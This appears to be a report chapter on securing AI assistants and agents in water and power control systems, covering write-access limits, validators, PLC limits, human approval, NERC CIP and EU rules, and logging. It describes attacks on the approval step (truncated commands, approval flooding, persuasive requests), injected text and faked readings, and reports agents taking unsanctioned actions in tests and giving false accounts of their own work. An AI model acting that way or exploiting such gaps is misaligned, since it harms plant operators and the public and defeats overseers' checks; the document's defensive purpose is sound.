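Removing write access works reliably only if the utility removes it from the account the AI tool uses. *IndustriConnect* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP servers for industrial protocols with a setting that disables writing. The setting worked in all the paper's tests, which used simulated devices. But if the server's account can still change the plant, anyone who can edit the setting can turn writing back on. An account without write permission is safer because the SCADA system will reject the command whatever the MCP server does.

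When the assistant can only propose values, as at the utility now, having operators type them into the SCADA screen is a safeguard. A manipulated model can't change 40 stations in one second if somebody has to enter 40 numbers by hand. An operator can still enter a harmful value because the assistant recommended it. With human approval, the software already has a path to the plant and waits for a click, so a software error or a badly designed button can let a command through without one. Manual entry avoids this risk because the software has no such path.

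If the utility allows write commands, ordinary software between the model and the SCADA system should decide which ones pass. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) recommends this arrangement, in which the model only plans and an external validator checks every action before it reaches the plant. The validator should hold the SCADA login so that the model's application cannot bypass it. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for power-grid agents, likewise gives the agent no credentials for the equipment.

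Joo and Kim's checking program is a good model for the rules. It checks in turn whether the setpoint is on the permitted list, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently made a change. The last check keeps the agent from working against an operator. The program then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes.

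The pump assistant's permitted range is 3.0 to 6.0 bar at every station. With that rule alone, one command could raise station 17 from 4.2 to 5.8 bar. If the utility also limits each change to 0.2 bar and allows one an hour, the same rise takes eight commands and at least seven hours, which gives the operators time to notice. A limit of 0.4 bar a day would stop the rise at 4.6 bar on the first day. These rules cover one station at a time, so the utility also needs a limit across stations. If the assistant could change only four stations an hour, a manipulated assistant would need at least nine hours to reach all 40. The limits would also slow the assistant when a main bursts, so the operators would have to make the changes themselves.

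The allowed ranges must reflect the process, not just the data format. The Modbus server that Xavier and colleagues built rejects values outside 0 to 65,535, the range that fits in the message. This check prevents a software error, but a value of 60,000 could still be absurd for the pump that receives it.

A more ambitious check predicts a command's effect. TwinGridShield applies each command to a model of the current grid and calculates the resulting power flows before releasing it. The check depends only on what the command would do, so the persuasiveness of the injected text doesn't matter. *SiLR* (2026) tested a similar design against attacks, including faked readings that showed the agent normal conditions, and none of the 60 attempts succeeded. With so few trials, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

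SiLR's check took its readings directly from the simulator, where the attacker could not alter them, but a plant may have no such source. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) points out that earlier work on grid agents did not test what happens when the agent and its check rely on the same corrupted evidence. If a faulty sensor at station 17 reads too low, the assistant will propose raising the pressure and a check that uses the same sensor will pass the command, so a second pressure sensor would help more than a second model.

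### Checks in the controller and independent safety systems

Limits in the PLC apply to every command, whether it comes from the assistant, an operator or malware on the SCADA server. They can also use live readings. For example, the PLC at station 17 could block a pump from starting while the tank that feeds it is nearly empty. They keep working when the network fails because the PLC needs no outside connection to apply them.

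Setpoint limits in the PLC program protect the plant only as long as nobody changes the program, as the desktop agent on the engineering laptop could have done. An assistant that may change setpoints should therefore have no access to the software that programs PLCs. Limits can also be too loose, because engineers often set them to protect the pump, and a pump can run safely at a pressure that would burst an old pipe down the street.

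AI tools may be too unreliable to write the missing limits. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written PLC programs on simulated machines. GPT-5.5's programs completed 84% of the easy cases but only 25% of the hard ones, in which several jobs share equipment. On the hard tasks, they broke a safety rule in 32% of runs that involved moving workpieces and 65% of those that involved positioning machinery. Of the cases that passed a preliminary check of the code's form and its inputs and outputs, 37% still ended in failure or a safety violation.

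One program in that study also passed AI-generated tests that contained the same misunderstanding as its code. Both required the receiving device to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, so the gripper never let go. A person who knows the station should write its limits, or at least test them separately.

An independent safety system has its own sensors and controller, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state. At a pumping station, it can be as simple as a pressure switch wired directly to the motor's power supply, which the assistant can't influence because the switch has no network connection. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant had 11 automatic safety functions that the agent could neither change nor bypass, and they read the true state of the process even when a faulty sensor gave the ordinary controls wrong readings.

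Safety systems protect against physical damage, usually by stopping something, so a harmful command can still cause an outage. Six of the 11 functions shut the simulated plant down. In the leaking-drum case, the safety system worked as designed, but the plant still lost about 23 minutes of production time because of the agent's mistake. Equipment can also fail to respond. A safety system may signal a valve to open fully, but a blocked valve won't let more gas through.

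*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) lists TRITON, malware that targets safety systems, among notable OT attacks. A safety controller on the same network as the assistant is therefore only partly independent, even if the assistant has no function for interacting with it.

### Approving 200 proposals a day

People can catch mistakes that no fixed rule covers. For example, an operator may know that a crew is working on the pipe at station 17, which no sensor reports. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners want people involved in critical OT decisions. They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop", but don't forbid it. They are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. For tools that only give advice, they suggest putting the recommendations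 through the plant's existing change process.

The protection that approval gives depends on how many proposals the assistant makes and how often they are harmful. Suppose the pump assistant makes 200 proposals a day and one in 10,000 would do harm. It would make a harmful proposal about once every 50 days, and a reviewer who catches 90% of them would miss one about every 500 days.

A reviewer would not keep catching 90% of harmful proposals for long under these conditions. The reviewer sees about 10,000 harmless proposals for every harmful one. Reading 200 proposals a day for two minutes each would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, most of one person's shift. If reviewers also wrongly reject 1% of the harmless proposals, they will make 100 wrong rejections and an average of 0.9 correct ones every 50 days. They would learn from experience that their doubts are nearly always unfounded.

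The table shows the effects of reviewer fatigue and of hard limits that block 95% of harmful commands before anyone sees them. The 95% figure and the reviewers' catch rates are invented.

| Hard limits | Harmful proposal reaches the reviewer every | Reviewer catches | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 days | 90% | 500 days |
| None | 50 days | 50% (tired) | 100 days |
| None | 50 days | 0% (accepts everything) | 50 days |
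| Block 95% | 1,000 days | 90% | 10,000 days |
| Block 95% | 1,000 days | 50% (tired) | 2,000 days |
| Block 95% | 1,000 days | 0% (accepts everything) | 1,000 days |

On these numbers, hard limits with a reviewer who accepts everything do better than an attentive reviewer without limits. The row that combines 90% with hard limits is probably too optimistic, because limits and reviewers tend to catch the same mistakes.

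An average of one in 10,000 describes random errors better than attacks, because a single hostile note could distort the proposals for all 40 stations in one evening. A reviewer who judged each proposal separately and caught 90% of the distorted ones would still let four through. Switching the assistant off after catching the first would stop the rest, so the utility should give every operator the authority to do that.

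Attackers can also exploit the approval step. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes three ways to do this. A dialog may cut off a long command so that the user sees only the harmless beginning. A compromised server may send approval requests so often that users click without reading them. An assistant that has been helpful for weeks may present a harmful request with a convincing reason, and the user may trust it because of its record. The catalogue recommends showing the full command and its expected effects, limiting how often approval requests appear, and making high-risk requests look different from routine ones.

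The approval screen should also take its facts from the SCADA system and the command itself, not from the model. At the utility, it would show the station, the current setpoint, the proposed setpoint and the live pressure. The model's explanation could appear below, labelled as such. After the operator approves the command, the software should send exactly what the screen showed, with no chance for the model to rewrite it.

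A utility can measure how often its reviewers catch bad proposals by mixing in deliberately bad ones, which the software discards if anyone accepts them. With one test a week, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad proposals would have a measured rate between about 82% and 98% in most years. The tests also give reviewers a reason to keep reading, since they will see a bad proposal every week instead of every 50 days.

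The engineer reduced the load more simply by filtering out proposals that changed a setpoint by less than 0.2 bar. These made up most of the 200 and saved very little electricity. About 40 a day remained. Operators can spend two minutes on each, or 80 minutes in total, and typing the accepted values takes ten minutes at most. The operations manager agreed that the button was no longer worth the risk.

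### When there is no time to ask

Requiring human approval does not help if the damage occurs before anyone can answer the request. CISA and its partners recognise that with AI in direct control, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They cite this as a reason for caution, but it can also support automatic action, because a person who is too slow to correct an AI system may also be too slow to respond to the original fault.

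Plants already have automatic protection for physical emergencies that needs no AI. For example, a pressure switch can cut a motor's power almost at once. Language models are far slower. In the OperAItor tests, the average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check. These delays did no harm because Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding. In the fastest-moving scenario, the plant stopped about 414 seconds after the fault began without intervention. The slowest combination of model and check would have used nearly all of that time on one average decision.

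The case for automatic action is stronger for intrusions than for other emergencies, because the AI attacker in Booz Allen's research took over a network in six minutes. Le and Stadler, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, have trained an agent that would make 12 decisions in that time. They write that current OT guidelines leave the response to an intrusion largely to human operators.

The KTH agent learned by trial and error in a simulation (reinforcement learning) and is not a language model. The researchers tested it on an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent receives only six counts of network packets in each 30-second period. It uses these to estimate how far an intruder has got on each machine. It can then do nothing, reset one supervisory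 computer, reset the process at one tank, or reset everything. A reset restarts the target and gives it a new password and network address, which can interrupt the process.

The agent weighs an outage against an attack, so its decision to interrupt a town's water supply depends heavily on penalties that the researchers had to choose in advance. It loses 10 points for every period an attacker controls a tank, 3 for resetting a tank's process, 2 for resetting a computer, and 12 for resetting everything. If the agent looks only one period ahead, resetting a tank is worthwhile once the chance that an attacker controls it exceeds 30%. At that threshold, up to seven in ten resets could be unnecessary and the agent would still be following its instructions. If the penalty for resetting a tank were 9 points, the threshold would be 90%.

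Against three styles of attack, the best version came close to the performance of an ideal agent that could see everything the attacker did. Pogorelec notes that it estimates the intruder's progress using a model of the intruder's behavior, which a real defender would not have. Le and Stadler did not test it on other networks or compare it with human operators, and they leave operational safety for future work. The method is promising for estimating an intruder's progress, but it is not yet ready to restart real equipment such as pumps.

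The harm from a mistake by the agent depends greatly on the action it takes. If it wrongly resets a supervisory computer, the operators lose a screen for a while, but the PLCs keep the pumps running at their last setpoints. If it wrongly resets the process, the water may stop. An attacker who learned what triggers the agent could deliberately produce suspicious traffic to make it cause an outage.

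A plant could reasonably automate the first kind of action and keep a person in charge of the second. The fictional utility's firewall could automatically cut the assistant's connection to its provider, since the pumps don't need it. But if operators were using a computer to manage a burst main, the utility would want a spare screen available before it let any program restart that computer. The PLC limits and pressure switches have to keep the pumps within safe limits until somebody reaches the control room.

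## Approving AI tools and their later changes

The fictional utility's limits suit an assistant that reads one database and proposes setpoints, but they may no longer be suitable after an update like the one that added the alarm summaries. An owner therefore needs a procedure for approving AI tools and a list of changes that require an approved tool to be reviewed again.

The North American power grid is a useful example because its rules are mandatory and regulators audit companies against them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States, where a violation can cost a company over $1 million a day. None of the standards is written specifically for AI, so power companies have to work out how the general wording applies to AI tools.

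### What FERC's auditors reported

FERC staff published the lessons from their 2026 audits on October 13. The audits covered several US companies in the year to September 30, according to Ampyx Cyber. One of the three lessons concerns what the report calls "super intelligence" tools. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* notes that FERC's examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so the term covers ordinary AI assistants. Staff found these tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to the CIP standards. Companies generally had them under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. The lesson falls under requirements R4, R5 and R6 of CIP-004-7, the standard on who may have access.

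FERC's audit reports combine potential violations of mandatory requirements with voluntary security advice, as FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains, and staff's views do not bind the Commission. The 2026 lesson on AI should therefore not be read as a finding that AI tools had broken the rules. Ampyx describes specific failures for the other two lessons of 2026, such as a company that ran new generation for more than a year before registering it, but only uneven handling of AI. The report also offers considerations on AI under four other standards, but these add no new duties. The audits are non-public and cover few companies, so they can't show how common AI tools are across the grid.

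Audit staff request data, interview employees, watch demonstrations, inspect sites and check samples of records, including emails and logs. A company should decide what records to keep with these checks in mind. An engineer who can explain why an AI assistant has a certain login, but has no record of anyone approving it, would probably struggle in such an audit.

The AI lesson also follows from two that FERC staff gave in 2025. Staff told companies to consider the compliance risk of cloud services under CIP-004-7 and CIP-010-4, and to check the work of third parties they rely on for compliance. A cloud chatbot raises the first issue, and an integrator who uses one may raise both.

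### How the impact rating decides which rules apply

CIP-002 requires a company to rate its BES Cyber Systems as high, medium or low impact. The bulk electric system (BES) is broadly the high-voltage grid and larger power stations, and BES Cyber Systems are the computer systems it depends on. Under NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), a device counts as part of such a system if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to run reliably.

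Suppose a power company runs 1,600 megawatts (MW) of generation from one control centre and wants an AI assistant. The control centre is at least medium impact, because it passes the 1,500 MW threshold for generation on a single interconnected grid. An assistant that drafts maintenance reports wouldn't meet the 15-minute test, but an agent that can change a generator's output probably would. An assistant that only proposes changes is harder to classify, because its effect depends on whether the operators really review them.

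The rules that apply to an AI tool can depend as much on where it runs as on what it does. Any device on a routable network inside the company's protected perimeter takes the highest impact rating found there, even if the grid doesn't depend on it. A server that runs an on-site model inside the perimeter would therefore come under the medium-impact rules on change management, even though it only reads data. The same model in a provider's cloud might come under none of them. This gives companies a good reason to keep AI out of the perimeter, but it could also lead them to replace an on-site model with a cloud service that is harder to check.

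An AI tool can also raise an impact rating by connecting sites that used to be separate. In 2026, FERC staff found affiliates and contractors controlling generation for several companies from one place. Each company had rated its own systems low impact, though the combined total met the medium-impact criteria. FERC did not attribute this to AI, but Ampyx points out that an AI update could have the same effect. If three companies with 600 MW each let one shared agent set their output, the agent would control 1,800 MW, but none of the three would see a reason to change its own rating.

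Companies with only low-impact systems mostly follow a lighter standard, CIP-003. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a new version that adds controls to authenticate remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. FERC put the cost at about $34,000 for each small company, including three years of paperwork. These controls would help against someone who stole an AI tool's login, but they don't require a company to record changes to the tool.

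### What the other standards require

The table shows how the main standards bear on an AI tool at a high- or medium-impact site.

| Standard | What the company must do | What to check for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-004 | Authorise, review and revoke access | Which accounts, keys and sessions the tool uses, and who answers for them |
| CIP-005 | Control connections across the perimeter and secure remote access | Outside AI addresses, and agents working in remote sessions |
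| CIP-010 | Record configurations and authorise changes to them | Whether an update to the tool changes anything in the record |
| CIP-011 | Identify and protect sensitive system information | What prompts, uploads and search indexes contain |
| CIP-013 | Assess suppliers' security risks when buying | Where the model runs, who can change it and how much notice they give |

Under R4 of CIP-004-7, a company must authorise access according to need, check every quarter that each person with access has an authorisation record, and review accounts and privileges at least once every 15 months. The standard is written for human users, since it also requires training and background checks, which an AI tool cannot undergo. The company can still give the tool its own account, make a named employee responsible for it, and include it in the reviews. If the tool uses an engineer's account instead, it will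 not appear in the authorisation records or the logs.

R5 covers the removal of access, and gives the company 24 hours after somebody leaves to remove their ability to log in remotely. Disabling the password may not be enough if that person had connected an assistant to the company's systems, because such connections often use a separate token, a stored credential that can keep working after a password change. The leaver's checklist should therefore include tokens, API keys and any agents the person set up.

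R6 applies the same approach to BES Cyber System Information, information that somebody could use to gain unauthorised access or threaten the system. Network diagrams and collections of network addresses can qualify, but a single address without context doesn't. *Access Management for BES Cyber System Information* (Barber, 2026) describes this information as "actionable information that poses a direct security threat". Barber works for Texas RE, one of the six regional bodies that monitor compliance for NERC.

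This distinction is hard to apply to an assistant that searches documents. A thousand old emails that each mention one address may fall outside the definition, but if an employee asks the assistant for every address at a substation, the resulting list could meet it. Labelling individual files won't catch this, so the company should also test what the assistant can compile. Under CIP-011, the company must protect information that meets the definition wherever it goes, including copies stored by a chatbot provider.

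CIP-005-7 requires a stated reason for every permitted connection across the perimeter, inbound or outbound, and requires all others to be blocked by default. The water utility's "licence" rule would not have covered the alarm summaries. CIP-013 requires a supplier risk plan that covers, among other things, notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities and checks that software is genuine. It does not list notice of a new AI model, so the buyer has to ask for that separately.

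### When an agent logs in

CIP-005-7 has stricter rules for what NERC calls Interactive Remote Access. A person's computer must connect to the protected system through an intermediate system, as myctrl.tools' *CIP-005-7 2.1* shows. The company must also encrypt the session and require multi-factor authentication, such as a password and a code from a phone. Whether these rules cover an agent's session depends on the definition of Interactive Remote Access, which NERC wrote with people in mind.

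The current definition covers "user-initiated access by a person" who uses a remote access client or other remote access technology. It excludes "system-to-system process communications" but does not specify where these begin, so an agent can fit either category.

| What happens | Likely result under the current definition |
|---|---|
| An engineer logs in from home and lets an agent work in the session | Interactive Remote Access |
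| An engineer tells an agent to log in and check a generator | Unclear |
| An agent logs in every night on a schedule | Probably system-to-system communication |
| An agent runs on a computer inside the perimeter, with its model in the cloud | Not Interactive Remote Access |

The rules apply when an engineer logs in, because a person has started the access, even if an AI agent then does all the work. They give less protection than they appear to, because the agent could keep issuing commands for hours after the engineer has left.

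The request to "log in and check a generator" can reasonably be read in two ways. The agent may be the "other remote access technology" that a person is using, in which case the strict rules apply. Or the engineer may only have asked for a result, and two computer systems then communicate, in which case the exclusion applies. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because the agent chooses its commands much as a person would. The exclusion more naturally describes a fixed program that copies the same 20 readings every night.

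The definition depends on where a session originates, so it does not cover an agent inside the perimeter, even though the agent's commands may come from the provider's model on a distant server. The company has to control the connection between the agent and the model through its rules on outbound connections.

NERC's revised definition, which FERC approved in March 2026, leaves open whether the rules cover an agent's login. It still requires access "by a person" and excludes system-to-system communication. It also drops the phrase about remote access technology, which was the best textual support for treating an agent as an engineer's tool. Under the new wording, a company could more easily argue that an agent's login is outside the rules.

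Whichever reading is correct, the firewall must still block any connection that has no stated reason, and the company must be able to identify and cut off vendors' active remote sessions, including system-to-system ones. The safest policy is to treat every agent that can choose its own commands as Interactive Remote Access. The agent should have its own login, and its session should close when the engineer's does. This takes little effort, and the company won't have to defend the more convenient reading to an auditor.

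### When the vendor changes the model

The rules on configuration changes have a clearer gap. NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version now in force, requires a company to record a baseline for each high- and medium-impact system and associated equipment. The baseline covers the operating system or firmware, commercial or open-source software, custom software, network ports that other machines can reach, and security patches. To change any of these, the company must authorise and document the change, work out beforehand which security controls it could affect, check those controls afterwards, and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test the change first where technically feasible, and look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

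Suppose the fictional power company's assistant consists of a small program in the control centre and a model on the provider's servers. One night the provider replaces the model. The program in the control centre has the same version number, the same ports are open, and nobody has installed a patch. None of the five items has changed, so the company has nothing to authorise and the 35-day check would find nothing. But the operators may get different advice the next morning. Ampyx Cyber's warning about undetected model changes refers to this gap.

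An on-site model is easier to bring under the standard. If an updated model arrives as part of a software package, the package's version number changes, which changes the baseline. If the vendor supplies only a new file of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), the company could argue that the file is data, not software. NERC's definition of a Cyber Asset includes data, but the baseline list does not.

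Even when a new model does trigger the duties, the required tests check only that security controls such as firewalls and passwords still work. They do not assess the quality of the model's advice, so a model that had begun to propose dangerous settings would pass.

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the approved successor, replaces the baseline with a test based on effects. Companies must authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" under CIP-005 or CIP-007, the standard on system security. This could cover some model updates that the current version misses. If a company uses AI to flag suspicious events in its logs, a new model might miss some that the old one caught, which would change how a security control behaves. A new model that gives worse advice on generator output would still be outside the rule. The company also defines which changes count, so two companies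 with the same tool could reach different conclusions.

In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved this standard and ten others, mainly so that companies can run several virtual computers on shared hardware. The standards become mandatory on July 1, 2028, but companies could adopt them from November 26, 2026 by notifying their regional body. Between those dates, an auditor may therefore check two companies under different change rules.

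The new standards also let a company depart from some requirements when a system cannot meet them. NERC's example is a closed "black box" device with few settings, which would also describe some AI appliances. FERC worried that companies would grant themselves these exceptions without regulators seeing them. It ordered NERC to set criteria for exceptions, make companies report each one and its alternative safeguard, and send FERC anonymised totals every year.

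### What an approval should contain

A company can close most of these gaps with its own procedure, and a small water utility can use the same one. The fictional utility's engineer wrote it on two pages:

1. The person who wants the tool describes its purpose and what it must never do. For the pump assistant, the description is "proposes pressures to save electricity; never sends a command".
2. The engineer completes the inventory entry and logs in with the tool's own account to see what it can open and change.
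3. The owner of the data decides what may leave the plant. At a power company, somebody also checks the impact rating.
4. The engineer tests the tool on past situations, including some with hostile text, and saves the results.
5. A named manager approves the tool for a year at most and confirms who can switch it off.

Step 2 matters because a tool may use any access it has, even if the task doesn't require it. According to Ampyx Cyber, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer refused it. These were cybersecurity tests, so the rate is a poor guide to how often a pump assistant in a plant would do the same, but they show why an approval based only on the intended task is too weak.

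The approval also lists the events that reopen it. The middle column below adapts a list from Ampyx to the fictional utility.

| Change | Example | What to repeat or record |
|---|---|---|
| New account or permission | The pump assistant gets a SCADA login | Full review; permissions before and after |
| New connector | An MCP server links the assistant to the maintenance software | Full review; list of functions and reachable systems |
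| New data | The assistant starts to read contractors' notes | Data owner's decision; tests with hostile text |
| New model version | The provider replaces the model | Past situations; model identifier, date and decision on going back |
| Changed approval point | Small setpoint changes go through without an operator | Full review; new limits and who set them |
| New vendor feature | Alarm summaries appear after an update | Inventory entry; way to turn the feature off |

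A full review after every update would overwhelm a small team. If each of the utility's seven tools had one update a month and each review took two days, the engineer would spend 168 days a year on reviews. The utility therefore keeps the full review for changes that give a tool more access or let it do more. A new model version gets only the saved tests if the tool's permissions stay the same.

The utility can control when a model changes if the provider lets customers request a fixed version by its identifier. Many providers do, though they eventually retire old versions. The engineer set the pump assistant to a fixed version and asked for 60 days' notice before that version's retirement. Customers often can't choose the model version used by AI features inside other products, so the contract should at least require notice of a new version.

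Tests on past situations can miss an increase in rare harmful proposals. Suppose the old model made one harmful proposal in 10,000 and the new one makes one in 1,000. A test of the new model on 300 situations would have only a 26% chance of producing even one harmful proposal. For a 95% chance, the engineer would need about 3,000 situations, and reading the proposals at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

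The engineer reduced this by running both models on the same 3,000 situations and looking only at proposals that differed by more than 0.2 bar. There were 90, which two operators read in an afternoon. In 12, the new model had proposed a higher pressure while an upstream tank was nearly empty. The old model had usually taken the tank's level into account. The utility kept the old version and sent the cases to the vendor, which made the tank level more prominent in the prompt. The comparison would have missed mistakes that both models made, so the PLC limits still had to cover those.

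An update may be too urgent to test before installation, for example if it fixes a security flaw. The procedure lets the engineer install such an update at once and run the tests within a week. Until the tests are done, the operators treat the assistant's proposals as untested, and anyone on shift can turn the assistant off.

### Rules for water utilities and in New York

The CIP standards don't apply to the fictional water utility. The main federal duty for US water systems comes from America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, which requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. An AI assistant belongs in that assessment, but the law doesn't specify who may approve it or what records to keep. In 2023, EPA told states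 to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction that October after several states and water associations challenged it in court.

Some states are moving faster. By November 16, 2026, 12 electric, gas and water utilities in New York must report to the state every use of AI in their operations and how they govern it, according to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*. State regulators said the growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gives the state a list that most regulators lack, but the list will soon be out of date unless the utilities also track changes.

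### The EU AI Act and NIST's guidance

The European Union regulates AI in critical infrastructure more directly. The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. The Act's preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity.

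The pump assistant would probably not qualify, because its purpose is to save electricity, while the PLC and pressure switches protect the pipes. It could qualify if the utility began to rely on it to prevent dangerous pressures. A utility that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can itself take on the maker's legal duties.

Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess each system before they sell it. Users must follow the instructions and assign trained people to oversee the system. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as water and power supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

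The Act also has a rule for later changes, which suits AI better than the CIP baseline does. A maker must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new model could qualify even if it runs on the maker's own servers and nothing changes at the plant. The maker can avoid a new assessment by describing planned changes in advance, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how broadly the maker may describe them.

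The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers more detailed guidance, which is voluntary for private utilities. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. A utility could use it to find gaps in its security programme.

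NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses. It proposed separate overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The catalogue already includes controls for approving changes and analysing their effects, and FERC staff have recommended it to power companies as additional guidance. The overlays for agents would probably be the most useful to a plant, since the CIP standards provide so little guidance on software that chooses its own actions.

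### Whether AI needs its own rules

The gaps in the CIP standards are a good argument for new rules. A company can meet every requirement and still not know that its AI assistant has a new model, and it can let an AI agent log in at night without the safeguards that apply to an engineer. Voluntary procedures fix this only at companies that adopt them, and the uneven handling that FERC staff found suggests that many companies will adopt different procedures or none. Cloud services also remain a problem. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in Order No. 919, but FERC ruled the request outside the scope of the case.

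Some people in the industry want to rewrite CIP-004 so that AI agents could get access much as trained and vetted employees do. A post on Energy Central, a website for the power industry, argues against this because a large language model "can never be definitively audited" and its faults can never be definitively fixed, since the same problem may return in a slightly different form. The post concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

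The objection to treating agents as employees is sound. A background check is useful because a person's record helps predict their behaviour, but a model can change overnight while keeping the same name. One faulty model could also make the same mistake at dozens of companies. However, the argument doesn't fully support a complete ban on agents controlling equipment. Plants can't fully audit employees either, so they limit what any one person can do. A fixed program between an agent and the equipment can be tested thoroughly even if the model can't. The case for a complete ban is strongest where no such program could recognise a harmful command.

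Supporters of the existing rules can point out that those rules already cover a good deal. FERC staff needed no new standard to examine AI tools' access under CIP-004-7. General wording also lasts longer than rules about a particular technology, and new standards take years. FERC opened an inquiry into virtualisation and cloud computing in 2020, NERC submitted the virtualisation standards in July 2024, FERC approved them in March 2026, and companies don't have to comply until July 2028. Detailed rules for the AI agents of 2026 could be obsolete before they took effect.

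Two narrow amendments would probably do more good than a separate AI standard. NERC could extend its definition of Interactive Remote Access to include software that chooses its own commands, wherever its model runs. It could also require companies to record the model version of any AI tool that can influence a BES Cyber System, and to test each new version before relying on it. The second amendment would work only if AI providers told their customers about new versions. NERC has no authority over those providers, so power companies would have to require this notice in their contracts.

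## Monitoring AI traffic and AI actions

Tests before approval can't find every problem. If the pressure at station 17 is far too high, the utility needs to know whether the assistant proposed the setpoint, an operator mistyped it, or malware sent it. Each cause leaves traces in different logs, and the people who set up those logs rarely planned to combine them.

### Tracing one setpoint change

The table follows one accepted proposal at the fictional utility, where operators still type setpoints into the SCADA screen.

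| Time | Event | Source of the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | An operator asks about station 17 | Assistant's application | Operator's name, full prompt, trace number |
| 02:10:05 | The application fetches readings | Application and second historian | Function, inputs, account, amount of data returned |
| 02:10:06 | The prompt goes to the cloud model | Proxy | Sending computer, destination, bytes each way |
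| 02:10:19 | The model proposes 4.4 bar instead of 4.2 | Application | Full reply, model version |
| 02:12:40 | The operator clicks "accept" | Application | Name, decision, exact value on the screen |
| 02:13:05 | The operator types 4.4 | SCADA system | Account, station, old and new value, trace number |
| 02:13:06 | The PLC stores the setpoint | SCADA system, reading back from the PLC | Setpoint now in the PLC |
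| 02:20:00 | The pressure settles | Original historian | Measured pressure |

Clicking "accept" records the decision but sends nothing to the plant. The last two rows are separate because a PLC can store a new setpoint even if a failed pump keeps the pressure from changing.

To link the records, the application creates a trace number when the question arrives and writes it into every record it makes. The operator types the same number into the comment field next to the new setpoint. Many industrial protocols have no field for the number, so the utility matches the PLC's new state to the command by station, value and time.

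It uses the same method when an operator forgets the number. A command counts as approved if somebody accepted the same value for the same station in the previous five minutes, and each approval can cover only one command. If each station has one accepted proposal per day, an unapproved command sent at a random time has about a 0.35% chance of falling within those five minutes, and it would also need the approved value to be counted as approved.

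Mismatched clocks cause more trouble than missing numbers. If the SCADA server's clock runs two minutes slow, its log can show the operator entering a setpoint before accepting it. All systems should take their time from one source, and somebody should check the PLC clocks by hand because those in old PLCs can drift.

Each record should come from the software that carried out the step, because the model's own account was sometimes false in Joo and Kim's tests. Copies should go immediately to a server where neither the assistant nor the operators can alter them.

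### What the joint guidance asks for

In December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and to collect flow and access logs for AI endpoints, the addresses where an AI service receives requests. Flow logs record which computers exchanged data, when, and how much. Access logs record which account made each request.

With both, the owner can track outgoing data by asset and by identity, as the agencies recommend. A single total for the whole company would have hidden the SCADA server's alarm summaries, which were small compared with an office's web traffic. In a list sorted by machine, they would have stood out on the first day because they were nearly 3,000 times the size of the usual licence check.

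The agencies also want owners to apply data loss prevention software to prompts and to inspect outputs. This software searches outgoing text for material that should stay inside the company, for instance by recognising the format of a PLC program or the names of measuring points. In replies, it can look for links, program code or text formatted as a command. The software needs unencrypted text, so it has to run in the assistant's application or at a point in the network built for inspection, such as a broker. It will probably miss a control sequence described in ordinary words or a photograph of a drawing.

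CISA also asks for a logged AI identity that is distinct from ordinary user and machine identifiers. Logs can't distinguish the assistant from the operator if both use the operator's account, or show who was using the assistant if everyone shares one account for it. The fictional utility therefore records both the assistant and the operator, in entries such as "pump assistant, for operator 7". This can't work for a desktop agent in an engineer's open session, so such an agent needs to have its own login or be denied access.

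Monitoring can also cover the quality of the AI's advice. In the guidance's example of a read-only tool that predicts maintenance, a statistical check flags predictions far outside the usual range, and staff track the results on the operators' existing screens. A similar check for the pump assistant could track how often operators reject its proposals. If the rate rises from its usual one in ten to three in ten, the model or its data has probably changed, whether or not the vendor has announced it.

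### The cost of a full record

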